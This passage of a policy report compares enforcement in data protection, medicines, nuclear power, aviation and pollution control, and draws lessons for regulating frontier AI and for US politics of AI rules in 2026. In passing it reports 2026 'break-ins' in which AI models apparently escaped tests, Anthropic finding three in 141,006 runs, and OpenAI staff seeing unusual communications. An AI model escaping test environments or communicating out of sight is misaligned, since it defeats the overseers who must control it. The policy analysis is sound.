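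Critics put more of the blame on the DPC itself. According to noyb, it has in practice not enforced the GDPR against big American technology companies. In September 2025 Niamh Sweeney became one of the DPC's three commissioners. PPC Land reports that she had worked for Meta for almost eight years and had run Facebook's public policy work in Ireland. Ireland also depends on these companies for jobs and taxes, which might make any Irish regulator cautious. The size of the fines is evidence that the companies haven't simply captured the regulator, but the European board had to push the DPC to raise some of the fines, including those for WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram.

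### Less tracking for a while, and fewer apps

The GDPR reduced online tracking at first. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied more than 27,000 popular websites and found that their use of outside technology vendors, such as advertising networks, fell by 15% for EU users in the week after the law took effect. By the end of 2018 this reduction had disappeared. Websites may have become less cautious once they saw that regulators were slow to punish anyone, though the study could not prove this. Many people had hoped the law would restrain Google and Facebook, but websites were more likely to keep the largest vendors when they cut back, so both companies gained market share.

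The best-known estimate of the law's economic harm comes from Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They collected quarterly data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from July 2016 to October 2019. The number of apps available fell by about 32% within a year, from 2.8 million at the end of 2017. They concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of all apps and cut the number of new ones by 47.2%.

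Janßen and colleagues also found that the number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. This suggests that developers could not reliably predict which apps would succeed, because otherwise the law would mostly have stopped apps that nobody wanted. Using a model of demand, they estimated that users would eventually lose about 32% of the value they got from apps. The apps that remained asked for less private information, but that was partly an older trend.

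A University of Oxford critique (2022) casts serious doubt on the figure for lost apps. Google had begun a large purge of outdated and low-quality apps at about the same time. On one day in March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR applied, its store lost 116,654 apps. Apple's store had no comparable drop, although the law applied there too.

The fall in new apps is better evidence, because Janßen and colleagues found that it also happened in Apple's app store, where Google's purge cannot explain it. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had developed, and one in seven had withdrawn one. But the GDPR covers any app that handles Europeans' data, wherever its developer is, so the study had no good comparison group of unaffected apps. Some of the decline may have happened anyway in a crowded market. Peltzman's study of the 1962 drug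 law had much the same problem. The GDPR probably discouraged many new apps, but nobody has shown that it removed a third of the existing ones.

### Deadlines for regulators, looser rules for companies

The EU published a law on procedure in December 2025 to speed up these cases (European Parliament, *Further specifying procedural rules relating to the enforcement*). Regulators will have 15 months to complete an investigation and can extend this by 12 months (McCann FitzGerald, *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*). They must resolve simple cases within 12 months and can close a case early if the company has already stopped the violation. The rules apply only to cases opened after 2 April 2027 (Mondaq, *Looking forward to GDPR enforcement*).

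The DPC took about 37 months to reach a draft decision in its Facebook inquiry, so even the extended deadline of 27 months would have saved about 10 months. But the reform does not shorten court appeals, which are holding up most of Ireland's fines.

The European Commission also wants to loosen the GDPR itself. In November 2025 it proposed that information should count as personal data only if the organisation holding it can identify the person, according to Jones Day's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2025). A company that held detailed records without names might then fall outside the law. The proposal would also make it easier to train AI on personal data without consent. Supporters of reform say the GDPR burdens European companies. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, has argued that it raises their data costs by about 20% compared with American firms.

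Europe's data protection authorities firmly opposed the new definition in February 2026, according to Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus GDPR update*. By May a draft compromise between the member states had dropped three of the Commission's four main changes to the GDPR, which disappointed Truth on the Market (*EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, 2026). The governments agreed their position on 21 October. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they would keep the existing definition but make AI training easier. The change on AI training would create "massive loopholes for AI", according to noyb. The governments still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

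### How Italy took ChatGPT offline

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. It cited the leak, doubts about whether OpenAI could lawfully use people's data, and the lack of an age check. Any national regulator in the EU could act against OpenAI because the company had no base there yet. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy almost immediately.

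The Garante set out its conditions for lifting the ban on 11 April, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April. By then OpenAI had explained more clearly how it used personal data for training and had given Europeans a form to object to that use. It also asked Italian users to confirm that they were adults, or at least 13 with a parent's permission. These improvements were modest, since a child could falsely confirm their age. The Garante had not settled the harder question of whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training on people's data.

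The ban disrupted users' work at first. Kreitmeir and Raschky used records from the coding platform GitHub to compare the hourly output of programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. Searches for tools to get around the ban rose, which may help explain the recovery.

### The fine that did not survive

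The Garante continued its investigation and formally accused OpenAI of violations in January 2024. On 2 November 2024 it fined the company €15 million, mainly for training ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis and not properly informing people, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The Garante also found that the company had failed to report the leak and had not run the information campaign required by the April 2023 conditions. It ordered OpenAI to run a new six-month campaign in the Italian media.

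A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI guarantee the full amount. A year later it annulled the whole decision without examining whether OpenAI had broken the law. Ireland had become the lead regulator on 15 February 2024, when the DPC recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's European seat. The Garante argued that this did not matter for violations that were already over, but the judge disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European board that an unfinished case has to move to the new lead regulator. Other countries' regulators had already sent their OpenAI files to Dublin. The Garante has removed its decision from its website, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

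A company under investigation can therefore take its case away from a strict regulator by opening an office in another country. OpenAI probably did not do this to escape the Italian order, because it had set up its Irish company six days earlier. But the case still moved to Ireland, which now has to decide whether to pursue the accusations. The AI Act avoids this problem for frontier models by having the Commission's AI Office supervise them.

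### Why the order was faster than the fine

OpenAI changed ChatGPT within a month of the emergency order. The fine took 19 months to impose and was annulled 16 months later, so OpenAI paid nothing.

Part of the difference is legitimate. To punish a company, a regulator has to prove a violation and hear the company's defence, whereas an emergency order is temporary and the regulator can lift it. But the companies' incentives also differ. OpenAI lost Italian users every day that ChatGPT was offline, so it wanted to settle quickly. A company waiting for the FDA to approve a new drug also loses from delay, but a company appealing a fine gains from each month that the case continues.

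Regulators are also more likely to make mistakes with emergency orders, because they act before they have all the facts. A mistake that leaves people without a chatbot for a few weeks is easier to accept than one that shuts down, say, a hospital's computer system. Emergency orders are also a poor way to settle difficult legal questions, as Italy's experience with training data showed.

Even the DPC has moved quickly when trying to stop a practice rather than punish it. In August 2024 it asked Ireland's High Court for an urgent order against X, which was using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot Grok. Within days, X agreed to suspend the practice.

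## What made enforcement work or fail across the cases

In most of the other cases, as in data protection, companies complied quickly when a regulator could stop something that earned them money, and slowly or not at all when it could only fine them. But some regulators that could have stopped a product did not do so in time, because they knew too little or trusted the company too much.

### The nine cases side by side

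| Case | What prompted the rule | What the regulator could see | Could it stop the product? | Independence | Penalty against the gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Fear of future harm | Companies' documents and answers; may demand access to models | Yes, but has not tried | Part of the EU's executive | Up to 3% of yearly turnover | Questions, no finding yet |
| American states | Fear of catastrophic harm | Published safety plans, reports of rare incidents | Not under California's frontier law | Separate from the companies | At most $1 million per violation in California | One state lawsuit over the break-ins, under older laws |
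| US federal government | The 2026 break-ins | What companies volunteer | No | No regulator | None | Promises from six companies |
| China | Control of public content | Companies' test results and officials' own questions | Yes, before public release | Independent of companies, not of the government | No public release until cleared | Companies wait, but for a content check |
| Medicines | Deaths in 1937, birth defects in the early 1960s | Evidence that companies must submit before sale | Yes | Separate agency, partly funded by industry fees | No sales until approval | Thalidomide never approved for morning sickness; fewer, costlier new drugs |
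| Recombinant DNA | Scientists' own warning | Grant holders' plans, without routine inspections | Mainly publicly funded research | Funded the research it regulated | Loss of grants | Universities mostly complied; companies largely outside |
| Nuclear power | A conflict of interest, then Three Mile Island | Daily work at each plant | Yes | Separate from the promoter since 1975, weaker since 2025 | A shutdown costs far more than a typical fine | Fewer unplanned shutdowns; very expensive plants |
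| Boeing 737 MAX | Two crashes led to the 2020 reform | Mostly what Boeing passed on | Yes, but acted late | Boeing's employees did most of the checks | Criminal penalty based on what Boeing saved on training | 346 deaths; the reform kept delegation |
| Data protection | Concern about the use of personal data | Complaints and companies' replies | Yes, by ordering a practice to stop | Independent by law, but Ireland relies on the companies for jobs and taxes | Up to 4% of yearly turnover, mostly unpaid in Ireland | Slow cases, quick changes after urgent orders |

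The power to stop a product worked best when the company had to convince the regulator that the product was safe. The FDA had this advantage with thalidomide, but the FAA lost it once the Boeing 737 MAX was in service. The EU's AI Office is now in the FAA's position, because frontier models are already on sale and the office would have to justify withdrawing one.

In several cases, someone close to the danger noticed it early. Engineers understood the faults that led to Three Mile Island and the MAX crashes, but their warnings did not reach anyone who would act on them. The Hugging Face break-in may be another such case. Zhang Ying (2026), writing for the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that OpenAI's team saw unusual communications during tests in May and let the training continue. Regulators needed ways to receive and act on such warnings more than they needed longer incident reports.

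The evidence on whether regulators need to be independent is more mixed. China's internet regulator answers to a government that promotes AI, yet it makes companies wait for approval. The FAA was a separate agency but depended on Boeing's engineers. Whether a company needs the regulator seems to matter more than where the regulator sits in the government. A drug company needs the FDA's approval before it can earn anything from a drug, so the industry has gained less influence from the fees it pays the agency than one might expect.

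Governments can adopt strict rules without a disaster, as the EU did with the GDPR and the AI Act. But the strongest reforms in medicines, nuclear power and aviation followed deaths, injuries or at least a frightening accident.

This comparison can't show that the power to stop a product causes companies to comply. Governments tend to give regulators that power over products people already fear, and companies may be more careful with those anyway. Studies that compare similar companies under different enforcement are better at separating the effect of enforcement from the effect of that existing caution.

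### Do inspections make companies safer?

California's workplace safety inspectors choose some of the firms they visit at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) used this to measure the effects of inspection, comparing 409 randomly inspected firms in dangerous industries with 409 similar uninspected firms, using records from 1996 to 2006. Inspected firms had 9.5% fewer injuries afterwards, relative to the comparison group, and the cost of their injury claims fell by 26%. The study found no loss of jobs or sales, and inspected firms were no more likely to close.

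Firms were chosen for inspection at random, but the researchers did not know which firms had been in the draw and lost, so they compared the inspected firms with firms of the same kind in the same industry and region. Inspectors also had some freedom to skip firms on the list. The U.S. Department of Labor, in a review under the same title, therefore rated the evidence "moderate". It noted, however, that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, which makes it more likely that the inspections caused the difference.

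In a trial described by the foundation Arnold Ventures, the same researchers later studied a federal programme that inspects workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. They could use the government's own random selection of workplaces. In 2023 they reported that each inspection prevented about 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction.

The effect of inspections has varied over time, though. *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack 2007), a review for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), cites a study which found that federal workplace inspections reduced injuries by about 19% in 1979–85, 11% in 1987–91 and only 1% in 1992–98. Inspections that ended in a penalty had a significantly stronger effect than those that didn't.

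More inspections may also achieve little if they go to the wrong places. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with an environmental regulator in India to double inspections at a group of factories, assigning the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The regulator's inspectors had been visiting the factories they expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year, and half the factories less than once a year. The researchers estimated that visits chosen this way reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That estimate comes from a model fitted to the experiment, so it is less certain than the finding about compliance.

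There are so few frontier developers that an AI regulator would hardly need help choosing which ones to inspect, but it would have trouble choosing what to look at inside them. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three break-ins. An inspector who sampled a few hundred of those runs would very probably have found none.

### Who pays the auditor

Since Illinois and the White House accord both rely on outside auditors, the best evidence on how to organise audits comes from an unexpected place. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. About half kept the old system. For the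 rest, the researchers changed four things:

- they assigned an auditor to each factory at random
- they paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool
- independent engineers made unannounced visits to recheck 20% of the readings
- in the second year, more accurate auditors earned more

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

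Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring more honest people. The factories then polluted 28% less, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the trial. The dirtiest factories cut their pollution most. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors statewide in 2015.

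The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. They also warned that the results might not apply to other industries or countries. Accurate audits were useful partly because Gujarat's regulator acted on evidence. According to its records, it carried out 8,627 inspections of the factories in the study over about four years and issued 4,269 warnings or penalties, some as severe as cutting off a factory's electricity.

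The White House accord has none of these features. Even under the stricter June draft of a federal law, developers would have hired their own auditors.

Gujarat's system would be harder to copy for AI than for factories. Two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers, but two teams that test the same model for dangerous abilities may disagree because one was better at getting the model to show them. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms to choose from in the first year. With only a few qualified evaluators, a random draw would often pick one that already works for the developer. Paying evaluators from a central pool would still be feasible, and a regulator could ask a second team to repeat some of the tests.

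### An industry that policed itself

The chemical industry started a safety programme called Responsible Care in 1989, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged every chemical company's reputation. The American industry association required its members to adopt over 100 management practices for things such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. Companies set their own targets and graded their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

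*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme became cleaner, using data on 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996 and weighting each chemical by its toxicity. In 1990, members tended to be dirtier than other firms in the same line of business, and they then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox found no evidence that the programme had helped. They were cautious about concluding that it had done harm, because the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for permanent differences between companies.

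The whole industry nearly halved its toxic emissions in those years, so a member company could truthfully advertise great progress since joining. Without non-members for comparison, the programme would have looked like a success. Its supporters can fairly object that King and Lenox measured only emissions, and that members may have improved in other ways, such as preventing accidents.

From 2005 the programme required members to get certified by outside bodies, but this did not visibly help either. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) covered 821 plants and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, covered 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents, though accidents are rare enough that a modest improvement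 would be hard to detect.

One likely reason outside checks worked in Gujarat but not in the chemical industry's programme is that a bad result had more serious consequences in Gujarat. A factory there could lose its electricity, while a chemical company risked at most its membership of an association that, when King and Lenox wrote, had never expelled anyone for breaking the programme's rules.

The nuclear industry's institute, INPO, did better with a similar idea, partly because a regulator backed it. According to King and Lenox, INPO twice passed its findings about a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programmes draw on the threat of regulation or pressure from campaigners, and need an impartial check of who complies. Frontier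 AI has few companies, as nuclear power did, but they compete fiercely, and no American regulator backs the accord.

### One company's fine is another's warning

Gray and Shimshack's *The Effectiveness of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement* (2011) reviewed research on pollution rules, most of it American. It found consistent evidence that enforcement reduced later violations, both at the company targeted and at other companies, and that it also reduced pollution.

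Fining one company can substantially reduce violations at others. In a study of 217 pulp and paper mills, which Shimshack describes in his 2007 review, one additional fine reduced water pollution violations across the state by about two thirds in the following year. Nearly all of the reduction came from mills other than the one fined. The effect shrank to 27% in the second year, which suggests that a regulator has to keep acting to stay credible. Formal notices of violation without a fine had little effect.

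In another survey, 89% of firms could recall an enforcement action against another company, and 63% had done something in response. Managers often remembered what the other company had done wrong but not how much it had paid. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could therefore influence other developers even if the penalty is small, as long as the case leads to a clear result.

Larger fines reduce violations less than one might expect. When the maximum fines for hazardous waste violations rose 10- to 20-fold, the chance that a facility broke the rules fell by only about 15%. *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* (Earnhart and Friesen, 2023) studied waste water from American chemical plants and found that when the likelihood and severity of punishment were both already high, raising the likelihood worked better than raising the severity. When both were low, raising either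 one was counterproductive. This is a single study of one industry, but it gives reason to doubt that legislators could fix a rarely enforced AI law just by adding a few million dollars to the maximum fine.

Many of these studies are weaker because they rely on pollution figures that companies report themselves. Shimshack cites one in which serious violations fell but paperwork violations rose when states spent more on environmental protection. Some companies may have become cleaner, and others may have stopped reporting. Similarly, if the number of AI incident reports fell after a big fine, the cause could be fewer incidents or less reporting.

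### When breaking a rule pays

Economists usually explain these results with a simple model from the work of Gary Becker and George Stigler. A company that cares only about money complies if

C < p × F

where C is the cost of complying, p is the chance that the company will have to pay a penalty, and F is the size of the penalty. The product p × F is the expected penalty. The relevant chance is the one the company perceives, as The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement* (2012) points out, which is why a fine on a neighbour can change its behaviour.

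If an AI developer with annual turnover of €20 billion skipped a legally required safety measure to save €50 million, the EU could fine it up to 3% of turnover, or €600 million. Under a law like California's, the maximum fine for one violation would be $1 million.

| Chance of a penalty | Expected penalty at 3% of turnover | Expected penalty with a $1 million cap |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | €30 million | $50,000 |
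| 25% | €150 million | $250,000 |
| 100% | €600 million | $1 million |

Under the European rule, a 25% chance of the full €600 million fine makes it cheaper to comply, because the expected fine is €150 million, three times the €50 million the company saves by not complying. The capped fine doesn't make complying cheaper even if the state catches the company every time, because the state would have to prove dozens of separate violations before the total exceeded the saving. The European fine is also too small to make complying cheaper if the chance drops to 5%. In this example, the chance has to be above about 8% (50 divided by 600).

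The real chance of a penalty is unknown, because no regulator has yet decided a case under a frontier AI law. Data protection is a discouraging comparison, since European regulators imposed fines in only 1.3% of cases from 2018 to 2023. At that rate, the expected penalty in the example would be less than €8 million. But many of those cases were probably minor complaints, and the AI Office can watch a few large developers much more closely than a data protection authority can a whole economy.

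Slow enforcement weakens the deterrent further. If the company can earn 10% a year on its money, a €600 million fine paid after seven years costs it about €310 million in today's terms. With a 25% chance of having to pay, the delay cuts the expected penalty roughly in half, from €150 million to about €77 million.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers fines, but orders to stop or correct something can cost a company much more. If the imaginary developer earned €10 million a day from a model in Europe, an order to withdraw it for 60 days would cost as much as the maximum fine. According to The Regulatory Review, companies paid $168 million in fines in 2011 as a result of EPA enforcement, which also obliged them to invest about $19 billion in controlling their pollution. That investment was more than 100 times as large as the fines and surely more useful to the public.

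The formula also does not distinguish between a company and the people who run it. Shareholders pay for a fine, while the manager who took the risk may already have collected a bonus for it. Managers serve prison sentences themselves, and those convicted of environmental crimes in 2011 received sentences totalling 89 years. None of the frontier AI rules now in force in the EU or California provides for imprisoning executives. The FRONTIER Act would make wilful violations of an emergency order a crime, although the acquittal in the Boeing case shows how hard it can be to convict an individual for decisions that many people shared.

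A company with a damaged reputation can also lose customers, staff and political goodwill. This threat probably matters to AI developers that sell to banks and hospitals. But it only works if outsiders can tell careful companies from careless ones, and King and Lenox warned that an industry programme can make all its members look alike. The White House accord could have this effect if all six companies announce an auditor and none publishes the findings.

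Finally, many companies obey rules even when breaking them would be more profitable. Some managers feel a duty to comply, and some violations happen because nobody understood the rule. Among Danish livestock farmers, those who knew the rules well had compliance levels 28% higher than those who didn't. A later review by Shimshack and the economist James Alm concluded that deterrence is important but cannot fully explain how companies behave. These findings give some support to the AI Office's habit of talking to developers first, provided it can identify those that don't respond.

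### What nine cases cannot prove

The table compares six features across nine cases, and many of the features occur together. The FDA, for example, gets evidence before a product is sold, can refuse approval and has a strong reputation, so its history can't show which of these made companies comply. Four of the cases are unfinished. A different author might also have chosen food hygiene or lifts, where enforcement is so routine that few people write about it.

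The benefits of the recombinant DNA guidelines and the drawbacks of the 1962 drug law are still uncertain because nobody can observe what would have happened under different rules.

A single case can still refute a general claim. The Boeing 737 MAX shows that approval before release does not guarantee safety when the company does most of the checking. Data protection law shows that very large maximum fines do not guarantee quick compliance. Baidu's five-month wait shows that a powerful AI company will accept a delay if the state insists.

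### How frontier AI differs

Gujarat's regulator was responsible for about 20,000 factories, while the AI Office has only a handful of frontier developers. The AI Office could get to know each developer well and even place people inside, as the nuclear regulator does. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks experts for advice on "embedded evaluations" of the most advanced models, which may lead to something similar. But when there are so few companies, each one is more important to the economy and the government. Closing one paper mill is a much easier decision than withdrawing a model that thousands of businesses use every day.

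AI also changes faster than any technology in the older cases. A limit on a factory's emissions can stay the same for years, and an inspector's experience remains useful. But a test that reveals a dangerous ability in one AI model may be far too easy for the next, so regulators have to keep developing new tests to detect as much as they did before.

Requiring approval before release would also put less pressure on an AI developer than on a drug company. A drug company earns nothing from an unapproved drug, but an AI developer can use an unreleased model to write software and speed up its own research. Delaying release would take away only part of the gain and leave the risks of internal use in place. The state laws only partly cover models before release. Zhang points out that Illinois's law names development as well as release, and that California's counts the computing power used to retrain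 a model, but that the main disclosure duties in both states still begin at release.

Injuries and pollution happen often enough for a regulator to count them, punish the worst offenders and see whether the numbers fall. But if a model helped someone start an epidemic, or copied itself to computers around the world, regulators might not get a second chance to enforce the rule better. A fine also can't exceed what the company can pay, so even certain punishment would deter too little when the possible harm is much larger. This is a good argument for checking the most dangerous models before companies use them at all, even internally. It also means regulators will have to learn from near misses, such as a model that escapes a test and hurts nobody, but SB 53 usually doesn't require developers to report those.

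## What pushes governments towards or away from binding AI rules

Most Americans want stricter regulation of AI, and the issue matters to them much more than it did a year ago. In November 2026, voters defeated most of the candidates whom AI campaign groups had backed in close races. But few voters consider AI the most important issue, and much of their anger is about data centres and jobs, which a frontier safety law would do little to address. Politicians who oppose binding rules can point to competition with China and to the money invested in AI. Models are also improving so quickly that a law may be out of date by the time it takes effect.

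### What voters want, and how much they care

In late September the AP-NORC Center polled 2,140 American adults on whether AI was developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% chose "too quickly" and 8% "too slowly". About eight in ten thought the government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control.

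Other polls asked about regulation directly. In *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the progressive polling project Navigator Research, two thirds of respondents wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, surveyed 2,980 people in October and found that 76% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, as did 68% of Republicans and 73% of daily AI users. The higher figure may partly reflect the wording, because someone who is happy with the existing laws but wants them enforced could also answer that the government does too little.

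Support for any particular regulator depends even more on how the question is asked. In a Harvard/Harris poll, 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026). When Navigator Research asked people to choose up to three bodies they trusted from a list, only 33% chose a new federal agency similar to the FDA. Independent experts came first with 48%, and 21% chose AI companies.

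Voters care about AI less than these majorities suggest. In October, 21% of Navigator Research's respondents put it among the five issues the president and Congress should focus on, compared with 61% for the cost of living and 41% for healthcare. In an Associated Press election-day survey of about 80,000 voters across all 50 states, about four in ten named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026). Gallup found that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities (Saad, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, 2026). Politicians therefore still risk fairly few votes by ignoring AI safety.

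That could change soon. The share of people who put AI in their top five issues rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. The rise was steepest after the summer's break-ins were disclosed, although the fight over data centres was also intensifying in those months. Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% thought the Democrats would handle it better, 21% preferred the Republicans, and 39% trusted neither. Either party could gain from taking the lead, but so far neither has had much reason to worry about falling behind the other.

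The public's worries about AI also extend beyond the danger that frontier laws address. WilmerHale noted that candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. On election day voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). In Ohio's Senate race, people who opposed data centres in their own community voted for the winner, Sherrod Brown, according to a CBS News exit poll (2026). The public does care about safety. In Navigator's poll, 44% of respondents ranked a category combining cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and threats to humanity among their top two concerns. But Congress could address much of this discontent with laws on data centres and child safety, without regulating frontier models.

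### What AI groups got for $79 million

Companies try to influence lawmakers through lobbying and elections. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, almost seven times as much as the year before. Meta reported more than $24 million, but that covered all the subjects it lobbies on. Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 midterms. Super PACs may spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.

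The money came from two rival camps. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. Anthropic has given millions to a related non-profit, on condition that it not spend the money on elections.

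The table shows some of the races that these groups and smaller ones took part in. Most of the figures come from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

| Race | What AI groups spent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
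| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's network: $4–5 million for the Republican Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group: just over $1 million for the Republican Mike Rogers | Rogers lost |
| North Carolina's 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for the Republican Laurie Buckhout in her primary. Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules: $612,000 against her later | Buckhout lost |
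| Colorado's 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against the Republican Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama's 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for the Republican Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost the general election |

Legislators could draw the clearest lesson from the New York primary, because Bores had co-written the state's RAISE Act. A person who sponsors a safety law may face an $8 million campaign, as he did from Leading the Future, but may also get even more help, as he did from Public First. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's light-touch camp did not gain a representative who shared its views.

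After the primaries, the groups mostly avoided close races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Chow concluded in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) that the groups opposed to regulation had struggled to turn money into victories. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

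These results do not prove that voters punished candidates for taking AI money, because Democrats did very well everywhere and most Republicans whom either camp supported in the closest races lost. Money may also buy influence without changing who wins. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how cryptocurrency groups, which Leading the Future resembles, back likely winners to reward loyalty. According to White, these groups' power in Congress depends on lawmakers' fear of them, and lawmakers have less reason to be afraid after November.

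The AI industry has had more success changing the wording of bills than influencing elections. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both lost their strictest provisions before becoming law, in negotiations that few voters followed. Even an unpopular industry can win concessions in such negotiations, because its lawyers read every draft.

### What companies ask for and what they oppose

In May 2023 Altman urged Congress to create an agency that would license powerful AI models. A month later *Time* reported that OpenAI had been lobbying European officials to weaken parts of the draft AI Act. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 and lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous", though he had proposed roughly that two years earlier. Since the break-ins, OpenAI has asked California to strengthen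 SB 53, but only in a narrow way.

Anthropic has been more consistent, but it has also opposed some strict rules. It asked California legislators to amend SB 1047 so that the state could not sue before harm had occurred. After legislators made some of the changes it wanted, it wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It endorsed SB 53 before the legislature passed it. Meta fought SB 1047 and refused in 2025 to sign the EU's Code of Practice, which it said went beyond the AI Act. A year later it signed the unenforceable White House accord.

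AI companies seem to accept duties they already mostly fulfil, such as publishing a safety framework, and resist any rule that would let an official delay a product. This explains their calls for regulation better than the cynical view that the calls are publicity, since Anthropic supported a law that binds it and OpenAI's 2026 proposal would place real burdens on OpenAI. In the older cases, companies usually complied because officials had the power to delay products, so a company's support for "regulation" is weak evidence that it will support the kind most likely to work. Its position on a particular bill's audits, penalties and emergency powers is much better evidence.

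Company support can still help a bill pass. When one leading developer says it can accept a law, legislators find it easier to dismiss a competitor's warning that the law would destroy the industry.

### Would rules hand the lead to China?

House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the United States could not have a moratorium on AI development because "then we will lose our edge to China", Roll Call reported. Altman's objection to approval before release also rested on America's lead. The argument is that binding rules slow American developers but not Chinese ones, so China could overtake the United States in a technology with great military and economic value. On this view, American restraint would not make the world safer from AI accidents either, because Chinese developers might be less careful.

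This problem would be most acute under a moratorium, but none of the leading bills in Congress contains one. How far a milder rule would set American companies back depends on how long it delays a release. Suppose they are six months ahead and every new model has to wait two weeks for an audit. Their lead shrinks by about two weeks in total, not two weeks per model, because developers can work on the next model while auditors examine the last. A nine-month approval process, however, could wipe out the whole lead, at least in products on sale. Competition with China is therefore a strong argument against slow approval, but a weak one against incident reports, audits and most disclosure duties.

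Some safety rules would help protect America's lead over China. A duty to guard model weights serves national security as well as public safety, because a Chinese company that stole an American model's weights would catch up very quickly. Chinese developers also need their own government's clearance before they can release a model to the public.

American policy on computer chips is also hard to reconcile with the argument. The Commerce Department has approved sales of advanced AI chips to China. Chips are among the main things Chinese developers lack, so selling them probably does more to narrow the gap than a two-week audit would, though defenders say the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Democrats have already begun investigating the approval, and WilmerHale expects the new Congress to examine the department's decisions on chip exports.

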